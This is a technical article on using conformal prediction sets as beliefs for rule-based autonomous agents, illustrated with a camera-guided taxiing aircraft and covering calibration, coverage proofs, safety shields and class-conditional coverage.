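# Conformal prediction sets as beliefs for a rule-based decision layer

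## Why a rule-based agent needs more than one guess from perception

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's single answer into a set of possible answers. The user chooses in advance the minimum probability that the set contains the right one. The method is useful for building autonomous agents, which are machines such as robots and vehicles that choose their own actions. In many of these agents, a neural network interprets camera images or other sensor data, and a small program of explicit rules then decides what to do. Software tools can prove that the rules behave as their designers intended, but such proofs rarely cover the network. The network's mistakes reach the rules in the same form as its correct outputs, so the rules can't tell them apart.

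### Perception and the decision layer

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes this division for robots at nuclear sites. Its example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste, takes a radiation reading at each waypoint and stays away from the steel drums. A layer of software, which may include a neural network that classifies images, condenses the raw sensor data. The decision-making program then turns the result into logical statements such as "there is an obstacle between waypoint A and waypoint B".

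Each of these statements is a belief, which here means only a stored entry that the agent's rules treat as true until it is removed. A belief may well be false. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, defines beliefs as the agent's view of its environment, which may be partial or inaccurate.

A rule links a goal or an event to a list of steps and a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs that must hold before the rule can fire. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to eat. If the agent believes that it has money and no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats, then adds the belief that it has eaten. Researchers call this type of program a belief-desire-intention agent because it also tracks its long-term goals (desires) and the goals it is pursuing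 now (intentions). The rules and the stores of beliefs, desires and intentions form the decision layer. Perception is everything between the camera lens and the reported state.

Luckcuck and colleagues confine neural networks to narrow tasks such as image classification and leave the executive decisions to rules, because people can inspect them. An operator who asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B can get an answer that cites a belief and a rule. Explicit rules are also well suited to proof.

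### What a proof about the rules covers

A model checker is a program that searches every possible run of a system for one that violates a stated property. Fisher and colleagues use the model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which runs on the agent's own code rather than a simplified copy of it. For each incoming perception, AJPF explores both what happens if the agent receives it and what happens if it does not. If a run violates the property, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds whichever perceptions the agent receives.

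One of their properties comes from the British Rules of the Air, which forbid an aircraft to taxi without permission. For the agent, this becomes the formula

□ (B taxiing → B clearance given)

where □ means "at all times" and B means "the agent believes". Both halves concern beliefs, and the control tower appears nowhere. If the agent registers a clearance that the tower never gave, it may start to taxi, and the property still holds.

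Fisher and colleagues intend this, arguing that no model of the real world is exact enough to prove what an action will do in it. They add that we judge people in much the same way, considering someone to have behaved safely if they took account of all the available information and competently made the safest choice. The proof distinguishes an agent that knowingly chose danger from one that did so unknowingly, which is useful for investigating accidents but less useful for protecting passengers. In the same article, they treat the accuracy of the beliefs as a separate subject for analysis and leave it to other methods.

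An agent can't always catch false beliefs on its own. The survey of belief-desire-intention agents describes a belief revision function that checks each new percept for logical conflict with the beliefs already in the store, but a false report that is consistent with those beliefs passes the check. In an example with a rescue robot, Fisher and colleagues explicitly assume that the sensors always detect a survivor, and conclude that the robot either finds the person or the area really is empty. This is much stronger than a conclusion about the robot's beliefs, but it depends entirely on the assumption. For a neural network, the assumption will be false some fraction of the time, and it would help to know that fraction.

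### An aircraft that steers by camera

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, is a good system for examining that fraction because several research groups have studied it. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested one version in a flight simulator. The network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing: the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A handwritten controller steers using those two numbers.

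Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds, with starting points up to 8 metres off the line. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, none failed, so the controller was not at fault. Dim early-morning light, an intersection with another runway and the aircraft's own shadow had spoiled the estimates. With the best network retrained on a wider mix of images, the aircraft met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%.

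Rules work more easily with a short list of states than with exact distances and angles. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the safe range, 8 metres to either side and 35 degrees either way, into five positions and three headings, which gives 15 states. Anything outside that range is a failure. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right, and its rules fit into a small table.

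| Believed position | Believed heading: left | Believed heading: straight | Believed heading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right or far right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

### A sound rule and a wrong turn

Suppose an aircraft is to the right of the centreline with its nose pointing left, towards the line. The correct action is to go straight, which in the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues brings the aircraft onto the centreline one step later. If the network gets the heading right but classifies the position as "centre", the belief store holds "centre, pointing left", for which the table prescribes a right turn. This turn cancels the correction, leaving the aircraft pointing straight but still to the right of the line. If the next image yields "centre, pointing straight",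 the rule is to go straight, and the aircraft continues alongside the line for as long as the misreading lasts.

No rule has failed. The property "whenever the agent believes that it is on the centreline and pointing left, it turns right" holds on every run, including this one, so a model checker would pass the controller both before and after the incident.

This misreading is common. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images, of which 3,304 were taken from the right of the centreline. The network placed the aircraft on the centreline in 1,119 of those (33.9%). It made the same mistake in 1,686 of the 2,693 images taken from the left (62.6%). Errors are more dangerous near the edge. If errors in position and heading are independent, as their model assumes, their error rates and rules imply that an aircraft at the far right and pointing further right has about a 20% chance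 of failure on the next step. Lighting also affects accuracy. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) count 964 correct classifications of "centre, straight" in bright images but only 499 in dark ones, where the network mistook that state for one with a different heading 621 times.

### A set of states in place of one label

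The counts from Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest that reporting several positions could help. The network almost never confused one side of the line with the other, placing only 4 of the 3,304 right-hand images on the left. Its errors were mostly between neighbouring positions. When its output was "centre", the aircraft was on the centreline in 3,440 of 6,548 images, just over half. If perception had reported "left, centre or right" in those cases, the report would have contained the true position in 6,245 of them, about 95%.

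A prediction set is a report of this kind, listing the labels or states that perception considers still possible for one observation. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true one. The improvised set above happened to reach 95% coverage on images the researchers already had, but nothing ensures the same coverage on the next flight. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples that played no part in training to determine the size of the sets, so that coverage on a new case is at least the level the user chose. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the examples and the new case are equally likely to appear in any order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the guarantee needs no assumption about the model and holds for any number of examples. A poor network leads to large sets, but the guarantee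 still holds.

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which the set at the 95% level is {B, D}, and interprets this as a 95% probability that the patient has disease B or disease D. That is slightly too strong, because the 95% applies to the procedure over many patients, and a particular set may deserve more or less trust than that. The paper also states that a higher level produces larger sets.

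A rule's guard can match a single label such as "centre" directly, but the label doesn't show which alternatives were plausible. A confidence score adds a number, say 0.9 for "centre", but nothing ensures that outputs of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and somebody still has to choose the threshold at which the guard accepts the belief. A set such as {centre, right} includes the alternative. If the nose is pointing left, the table prescribes a right turn for one member and straight ahead for the other, so the agent can detect the conflict before the aircraft moves. Conformal prediction can use the confidence scores to build these sets.

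Conformal prediction grew out of the theory of random sequences, which Vladimir Vovk, its best-known inventor, studied under the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*). *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), first published in 1998, describes an early method that attached a measure of confidence to a single label and did not yet output sets. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik tested it on 100 handwritten twos and sevens from US postal data. It made five errors and left one case undecided, while a support vector machine, then a leading type of classifier, made one error. They sensibly kept the support vector machine's labels and added their own confidence values. In 2005, Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the mathematical framework in the book *Algorithmic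 Learning in a Random World*.

Control engineers took an interest in conformal prediction later. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain why in their survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*: learned components are too complex for the usual model-based verification methods, whereas conformal prediction makes no assumptions about the learned model and runs fast enough for real-time use.

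### Decision processes and shields

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of decisions with random outcomes. It consists of states, actions and the probabilities of the possible next states, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the taxiing aircraft in which wind or a faulty actuator can alter a command. The command "go straight" takes effect with probability 0.9 and becomes a left or a right turn with probability 0.05 each.

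A shield is a component that removes actions that are too risky before the agent chooses. In each state, the shield of Scarbro and colleagues removes an action if the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps exceeds a threshold, assuming the agent makes the safest possible choices after that action. A state in which the shield removes every action is called a stuck state. Classical shields aim to rule out bad outcomes completely. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the strong guarantees these shields give on safety and freedom of action cannot carry over once a small probability of harm is acceptable.

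An ordinary shield treats the state it receives as correct, so a wrong label misdirects it just as it misdirects a rule. Scarbro and colleagues instead allow an action only if the shield would allow it in every state in a prediction set. Their taxiing aircraft is still used as a test case. For instance, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses it to compare shields that act on a single estimate with the conformal one.

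### The order of the work

Building such an agent starts with constructing the prediction sets, which requires deciding whether coverage must hold over all images together or for each of the 15 states separately. The choice matters because the network classified 84% of centreline images correctly but only 37% of those taken left of the line. The sets must then become beliefs that a guard can test, and the agent needs a way to act when the states in one set call for different actions. Together, the coverage level and the proof about the rules can then support a claim about the aircraft itself. That claim can easily fail, because an agent that acts on sets will steer to different parts of the taxiway than the one that gathered the calibration images. Calibration therefore has to account for the agent's own behaviour, and the sets may need adjusting while the agent runs. The last step is to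 test the assembled agent.

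## Building a prediction set from calibration data

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used way to build prediction sets, divides the labelled data into two parts. Engineers train the network on one part and hold out the other, the calibration set, to measure how wrong the trained network tends to be on new images. For the taxiing aircraft, the calibration set consists of n camera images, each labelled with the aircraft's true position.

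### The procedure

The method needs a nonconformity score, s(x, y), which measures how badly the label y fits the image x according to the network. A simple choice is one minus the network's softmax output for y, so a label with a low output gets a high score. Softmax outputs are confidence values, one for each label, that are never negative and add up to 1.

Once the designer has chosen a score and a miscoverage level α, four steps remain:

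1. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration images.
2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For each new image, compute the score of every possible label and keep the labels whose scores do not exceed the threshold.

The first three steps happen once, before the aircraft moves. The fourth takes 15 comparisons per image for an aircraft with 15 states. An older method, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it requires retraining the model for every candidate label, so the aircraft would have to retrain its network 15 times for each camera image.

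### A worked example

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and four calibration images have scores above it. If the threshold is 0.88, a label stays in the set when its softmax output is at least 0.12. The table gives invented outputs for the five lateral positions in two images, one bright and one dim.

| Position | Bright image: output | Bright image: score | Dim image: output | Dim image: score |
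|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Left | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Centre | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Right | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Far right | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The prediction set for the bright image is {centre}, and the set for the dim image is {left, centre, right}. If the network output only its top label, it would output "centre" for both images.

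A better network gives the true labels higher outputs, which lowers the threshold and shrinks the sets. At the other extreme, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* considers scores that are pure random noise. The sets are then random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage. With 15 states and 95% coverage, they would contain 14.25 states on average, too many to be useful.

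### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes exchangeability. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the calibration examples, each an image with its true label, and let Zₙ₊₁ be the new image with its true label, which the agent does not know. These n+1 examples are exchangeable if (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) for every reordering σ of 1, …, n+1.

Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this definition because the probability of drawing a particular list is the product p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(zₙ₊₁), which does not depend on the order of its factors. Draws can also satisfy it without being independent. If an engineer shuffles a fixed archive of images and takes 100 of them, every order is equally likely, but the draws are not independent because no image can appear twice.

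Assume for now that no two scores are equal. The proof has four lines:

1. Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new image's true label. The set contains that label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no greater than the k-th smallest calibration score.
2. Let R be the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among all n+1 scores, counting from the smallest. The condition in line 1 holds exactly when R ≤ k.
3. R is equally likely to be 1, 2, …, or n+1. **This line needs exchangeability.**
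4. The probability of coverage is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up.

Line 3 fails if new images are systematically harder than the calibration images, which can happen when an agent's steering changes what its camera records.

Line 3 also requires the designer to fix the score before looking at the calibration set. A network fits its training images more closely than new ones, so calibrating on training images would make the scores, and therefore the threshold, too low. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a subtler mistake, in which someone calibrates two models and then uses whichever had the lower error on the calibration set. This loses the guarantee, even though each model would have been valid alone. Engineers who want to compare networks or scores need a third set of images, separate from the training and calibration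 sets.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so coverage without ties is also below 1−α+1/(n+1). In the example, the bounds are 95% and 96%, and coverage is exactly 95% because 100 × 0.95 is a whole number.

Tied scores can push coverage above the upper bound, but the lower bound still holds. The proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) breaks ties at random and shows that d equal scores at the threshold add at most d/(n+1) to the coverage. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which applies the method to language models, attributes some of its unusually low miss rates to such ties. A network with coarsely rounded outputs could have the same problem, in which case its sets would still meet the lower bound but be larger than necessary.

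The procedure can also be interpreted as a statistical test, as *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) explains in detail. For each candidate label, the null hypothesis is that the new image with that label is exchangeable with the calibration examples. The p-value is the fraction of the n+1 scores, including the candidate's own, that are at least as high as the candidate's. The label stays in the set if its p-value exceeds α. In the dim image, "far right" has a score of 0.97. If two of the 99 calibration scores are at least that high, the p-value is 3/100, and the label is excluded.

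### Two scores and the hard cases

Coverage holds for any score, so the designer can choose a score based on the sets it produces. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proved that if the true probabilities are known, a single probability threshold gives the smallest average set for a given overall coverage. Adding a label to an image's set increases the set's size by one and raises its chance of containing the true label by the added label's probability. Adding the most probable labels first, across all images together, therefore reaches 95% coverage with the fewest labels.

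Tibshirani and colleagues obtain a similar result for any number of calibration examples. Among all methods valid for exchangeable data, the most efficient on average is a conformal predictor that scores each label by the inverse of its true probability. This score ranks labels in the same order as one minus the probability, and only the order affects the sets. A real network only estimates these probabilities, so neither result guarantees that its sets will be the smallest possible.

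The sets are smaller partly because they miss the true position more often on hard images. Suppose a shadow falls across the taxiway and the outputs are 0.40 for centre, 0.30 for left, 0.11 for right, 0.10 for far left and 0.09 for far right. With the threshold from the worked example, the set is {left, centre}. If the outputs are accurate, the aircraft is somewhere else 30% of the time. Average coverage is still 95% because the sets almost never miss on easier images.

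*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) introduced adaptive prediction sets, which are designed to handle such cases better. They give each label a cumulative score, which is the sum of its own output and all higher outputs. In the shadowed image, the cumulative scores are 0.40 for centre, 0.70 for left, 0.81 for right, 0.91 for far left and 1.00 for far right. If the 95th smallest cumulative score in the calibration set is 0.97, the prediction set contains every position except far right, with a total probability of 0.91. The same threshold gives {centre} for the bright image and {left, centre, right} for the dim one, as before.

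Romano and colleagues compared a single probability threshold with the cumulative score on simulated data with ten labels, in which some inputs were much harder to classify than others. They set the target coverage at 90% and estimated coverage on the worst-covered slice of the inputs. Coverage there was well below 90% with the single threshold, even when they supplied the true probabilities. It was close to 90% with the cumulative score when a support vector machine estimated the probabilities, and slightly lower with a random forest. The cumulative score's sets were only slightly larger with either model.

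This is probably a good trade for an aircraft, because several positions remain plausible in hard images, and leaving one out can hide a conflict between two rules. Larger sets will also reveal conflicts that don't matter, which may slow the aircraft down. The cumulative score improves coverage on hard images but doesn't guarantee it, because the proof still applies only to the average over all images.

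### How a set can be empty

Either score can produce a set with no labels in it. With one minus the probability as the score, the set is empty when no label reaches the required output. Suppose engineers improve the network until the 95th smallest calibration score falls from 0.88 to 0.30. A label now needs an output of at least 0.70. If the improved network's highest output for the dim image is still 0.55, the set for that image is empty. Sadinle and colleagues found that empty sets occur when the classes are well separated, when the required coverage is low, or when an observation fits none of the classes. In their example with three overlapping classes, requiring 80% coverage per class left a region where the set was empty. That region shrank at 90% and vanished at 95%, while the region where the set had several labels grew.

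With the cumulative score, the easiest images can get empty prediction sets. If the output for "centre" is 0.99, its cumulative score is also 0.99, which is above the threshold of 0.97, and every other label scores higher. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* avoids this by adding labels until their total output reaches the threshold, so the set always contains at least one label. This can make the set larger. For the bright image in the worked example, the output for "centre" is only 0.95, so the set must also include "right".

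Romano and colleagues instead allow some empty sets, using randomness to keep coverage from exceeding the target. In their example, three labels have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target coverage is 50%. A set with only the top label would have 60% coverage, so the method returns an empty set with probability 1/6, which lowers coverage to 0.6 × 5/6 = 50%.

An empty set always misses the truth, so it uses up part of the error allowance α. Adding labels to it can only raise coverage. Sadinle and colleagues suggest either inserting the top label from an ordinary classifier or gradually lowering the probability thresholds until no empty sets remain. They prefer the gradual method where ambiguity matters, because a single inserted label can make a doubtful case look certain. That objection is strong for an agent whose rules respond to ambiguity. The designer must in any case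 decide how the rules handle an empty set.

### How many examples calibration needs

If k is larger than n, the calibration set has no k-th smallest score. Lindemann and colleagues add an infinite score to the end of the list, which makes the threshold infinite, so every set contains every label. The guarantee still holds, but the agent learns nothing from its camera. To avoid this, k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ must be at most n, which requires n ≥ (1−α)/α. The minimum is 19 calibration examples for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001.

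At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so one odd image can determine the size of every prediction set. A larger calibration set also makes the actual coverage more predictable. The guarantee averages over many possible calibration sets, but an aircraft normally operates with one. If its calibration images happened to be easy, its threshold is too low for every later image.

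For independent draws, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much the coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Each calibration score has a corresponding probability that a new true label would score no higher. If the scores have a continuous distribution, these n probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of them, so it follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, with mean k/(n+1) and variance k(n+1−k)/((n+1)²(n+2)).

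In the worked example, coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. Around 44% of calibration sets would give coverage below 95%, and about 2.5% would give coverage below 90%. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, obtained the same distribution for the long-run fraction of covered cases, assuming only that the examples form an infinite exchangeable sequence and their scores have no ties.

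A coverage figure measured on test images varies even more, because the test set is also a random sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the measured figure follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which combines the variation from the calibration and test samples. With 99 calibration images and 100 test images, the figure's standard deviation is about 0.03. An engineer who measures 91% coverage in such a test has little reason to suspect a fault.

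### Coverage with high probability

One way to choose n is to decide how far coverage may deviate from its target. Marques calculated that keeping coverage within one percentage point of 95%, with 95% probability, requires 1,806 calibration examples. Halving the tolerance requires 7,278, about four times as many, because the spread of coverage shrinks with the square root of n. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 examples as a rule of thumb for a 90% target, since about 96% of calibration sets of that size give coverage between 88% and 92%.

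That rule of thumb doesn't hold for very strict targets. With 999 calibration examples and a coverage target of 99.9%, about 14% of calibration sets would give a miss rate more than twice the intended 0.1%.

For safety, coverage below the target matters more than coverage above it. A designer can choose a small probability δ and raise k until the chance of coverage below 1−α is at most δ. With 99 examples, using the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th cuts the chance of coverage below 95% from 44% to about 4%, but it raises average coverage to 98% and so makes the sets larger. More data allows smaller sets at the same δ. With 1,000 examples, the 962nd smallest score achieves δ = 0.05 with average coverage of about 96%.

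The same calculation gives a minimum n. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to the set of states a system can reach, uses the inverse of the Beta distribution function to find the calibration size for a chosen confidence. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, the most cautious choice possible, coverage falls below 1−α with probability (1−α)ⁿ, so n must be large enough to make this probability at most δ. The table compares the resulting minimum for δ = 0.05 with the minimum needed for a finite threshold.

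| Target coverage | Examples for a finite threshold | Examples for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

The figures in the last column are for independent draws. Video frames taken a fraction of a second apart on one taxi run are nearly identical, so 2,995 of them would provide far less assurance than 2,995 images from separate runs.

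## Choosing which cases the coverage guarantee must hold for

Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over images and calibration sets. If a hazard appears in 2% of frames and every prediction set for those frames omits it, coverage can still be 98%. A rule that sends the aircraft forward whenever the set omits the hazard would then fire on every frame that contains the hazard.

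*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% prediction intervals for patients' blood pressure could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage overall, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. People often overlook this limitation. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites applied papers that describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" uncertainty, although coverage can vary considerably between kinds of input.

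According to *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026), standard conformal methods tend to cover common classes more often than necessary and rare classes less often than they should. On a taxiway, the rare states are probably the ones near the edge, because a working controller keeps the aircraft close to the centreline. Scarbro and colleagues calibrate their shield with a standard conformal algorithm, so its coverage level is an average over all 15 states.

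### How often a rule fires on a false set

Let M be the event that the prediction set misses the true state, and F the event that a particular rule fires. Marginal coverage limits the probability of M, and M is at least as likely as M and F together:

α ≥ Pr(M) ≥ Pr(M and F) = Pr(F) × Pr(M | F)

Dividing by Pr(F) gives the bound for a rule that fires only on some sets:

Pr(M | F) ≤ α / Pr(F)

If α = 0.05 and a rule fires on 20% of frames, the bound is 0.25. In 1,000 frames, about 50 sets may miss the truth, and all 50 could be in the 200 frames where the rule fires. If a rule fires on 5% of frames or fewer, the bound is at least 1, so every firing could be false.

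A designer can also use the bound to choose α. To keep the false share below 5% for a rule that fires on 20% of frames, α must be 0.01. A rule that fires on 1% of frames needs α = 0.0005, which takes at least 1,999 calibration images. Lowering α makes the sets larger, so a rule whose guard needs a small set fires less often, and the bound falls by a smaller factor than α does.

Marginal coverage does limit false firings as a share of all frames, because Pr(M and F) is at most α. That may be enough for a harmless rule. But 50 false firings in 1,000 frames is far too many for a rule that could steer the aircraft off the taxiway.

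### Guards that require a single-member set

The obvious way to connect prediction sets to existing rules is to let a guard accept a belief only when the set has one member, but this can concentrate errors among the accepted beliefs. A set of all 15 states always contains the true one, and large sets seldom miss it, so most of the misses may fall among the single-member sets that the guard accepts.

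Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, measured this effect in drug screening, using data in which only 3% of the compounds were active against HIV. When they picked every compound whose prediction set was {active}, about 80% of the picks were wrong at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were wrong at 99% coverage. Marginal coverage stayed close to its target because most of the sets contained both "active" and "inactive", so they always included the true label.

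These figures are high partly because the score could produce {active} but never {inactive}, so an inactive compound either got both labels or counted as a miss. An aircraft's single-member sets could be much more accurate, particularly if most of them come from bright, easy images, or less accurate than average if the network makes confident errors on dark images. The coverage level doesn't show which is the case.

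Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, developed a method that calibrates for the selected cases. For an agent with one new image at a time, it works as follows:

1. Build a preliminary prediction set for the new image, and continue only if the guard accepts it.
2. For each candidate label, swap the new image and that label with one of the calibration examples. Recompute the preliminary threshold and check whether the guard would have accepted the swapped-out image.
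3. Repeat this for every calibration example. The examples that the guard would have accepted form the reference set.
4. Compute a new threshold from the scores in the reference set, and keep the candidate label if its score doesn't exceed that threshold.

The swap is needed because the preliminary threshold depends on the calibration examples, so selecting the calibration images with single-member sets would treat them differently from the new image. After the swap, the new example and those in the reference set are exchangeable given that the guard accepted the new image, so the usual proof gives coverage of at least 1−α among accepted cases. If engineers fix the preliminary threshold using separate data, the swap makes no difference, and the reference set is the calibration images that the guard accepts.

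Jin and Ren tested the method on predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care, with 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing. They selected the patients whose preliminary intervals were no longer than five days. Ordinary conformal intervals covered too few of these patients. The recalibrated intervals were longer and came close to the target coverage. In their drug experiments, ordinary sets could cover the selected compounds too often or not often enough, depending on the score.

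The reference set needs at least 19 examples for α = 0.05. If the guard accepts 20% of images, collecting them takes about 95 calibration images on average, or 495 for α = 0.01.

The recalibrated set may no longer have exactly one member, which is a problem for a rule-based agent. If {centre} becomes {left, centre}, the original guard no longer accepts it. Firing only when the second set also has one member is a further selection, so the firing bound applies again, but it is much tighter this time. If 80% of the accepted sets still have one member after recalibration, at most 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%, of those can be false.

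Jin and Candès avoid this problem by choosing a shortlist all at once and controlling the expected share of errors on it. Their method suits a laboratory with thousands of compounds better than an aircraft that must act on each image as it arrives. When there is only one case to decide, the expected share of errors is the probability that the rule fires and is wrong, which marginal coverage already limits.

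An engineer can also measure directly how often a fixed guard fires falsely. If the guard fires on 59 independent labelled images not used in calibration, and every firing is correct, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its firings are false.

### The impossibility of coverage at every input

Ideally, coverage would hold for each individual image x, so that no selection could undermine it:

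Pr(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−α for every x

Conditional coverage means that, for each possible new image X, the prediction set C(X) contains the true state Y with at least the chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data's distribution. Their results concern predictions of a number, such as a distance. As Barber and colleagues restate them, a method with conditional coverage for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability of occurring.

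Tibshirani and colleagues derive the result from the theory of hypothesis testing and extend it to finite lists of labels. They take an image x that has zero probability of occurring exactly, and compare the real world with a second one that differs only in that all 15 states are equally likely when the camera records x. The calibration set almost certainly doesn't contain x, so the data look the same in both worlds, and the method must produce the same sets for x. In the second world, a set of m states contains the true one with probability m/15, so 95% coverage requires sets of 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 states on average. The sets must therefore be that large in the real world too.

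Small prediction sets need a test with high power, meaning a high chance of rejecting wrong labels. A theorem from the 1950s limits the power to α when the data can't distinguish the two worlds. In that case, an agent would do just as well by ignoring its camera and reporting all 15 states 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

A digital camera can record only finitely many images, so each has some tiny probability of recurring, but no calibration set will contain enough copies of the same image for this to help in practice.

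The theorem applies to methods that must work for every distribution and at every input, so a designer can avoid it by giving up either requirement. Tibshirani and colleagues give an example that drops the first requirement. In linear regression with normally distributed errors of constant variance, the textbook prediction interval has the right coverage at every input. Nobody has a comparably trustworthy model of how taxiway images relate to positions.

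The other option is to require coverage over groups of inputs. Barber and colleagues first consider requiring it for every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. Marginal coverage with αδ in place of α is enough to achieve this, by the firing bound. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that means 99.5% coverage. They prove that essentially no method that guarantees coverage for every such group can produce intervals with a shorter expected length.

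Restricting the groups helps if the family of groups is simple enough. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide up in every possible way. The family of all balls in d-dimensional space has VC dimension d+1. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in 10,000 dimensions. Their results imply that with fewer than 5,000 examples, a guarantee that had to hold for every ball of similar images and for all exchangeable data would again be no better than stricter marginal coverage. If a designer instead groups images using balls defined by two recorded quantities, such as the sun's height and the distance along the taxiway, the VC dimension is only 3.

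### Calibrating each state separately

Label-conditional coverage requires the set to contain the truth with probability at least 1−α for each true state y:

Pr(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1−α for every y

*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Engineers split the calibration set by true state and compute a separate threshold for each. For a new image, the agent compares each candidate state's score with that state's threshold. It doesn't need to know the true state, because it tests all 15 candidates.

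The proof applies the standard conformal argument within each state. It only requires the new image to be exchangeable with calibration images from the same state, so coverage does not depend on how often the aircraft visits each state. Engineers can therefore place a simulated aircraft in each state and record as many images as they need, even if the state is rare in operation.

The table gives the minimum number of calibration images for all 15 states, assuming an equal number for each. The last two rows use the highest score in each state as that state's threshold and assume the images are independent.

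| Requirement | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One finite threshold shared by all states | 19 | 99 |
| A finite threshold for each state | 285 | 1,485 |
| 95% confidence in the coverage of any one state | 885 | 4,485 |
| 95% confidence in the coverage of all 15 states at once | 1,680 | 8,520 |

Images from ordinary taxi runs are a less efficient source. If a state makes up 1% of frames, engineers need about 1,900 frames to get 19 images of it, and 9,900 to get 99. With so few images per state, the sets are often too large.

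One remedy is to pool similar states. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups classes whose scores have similar distributions and computes one threshold per group. This guarantees coverage for each group, but for each class only if the grouping is right. On the taxiway, pooling each position with its mirror image on the other side of the line would probably give the left-hand states too little coverage, because the network that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied made more errors on the left than on the right.

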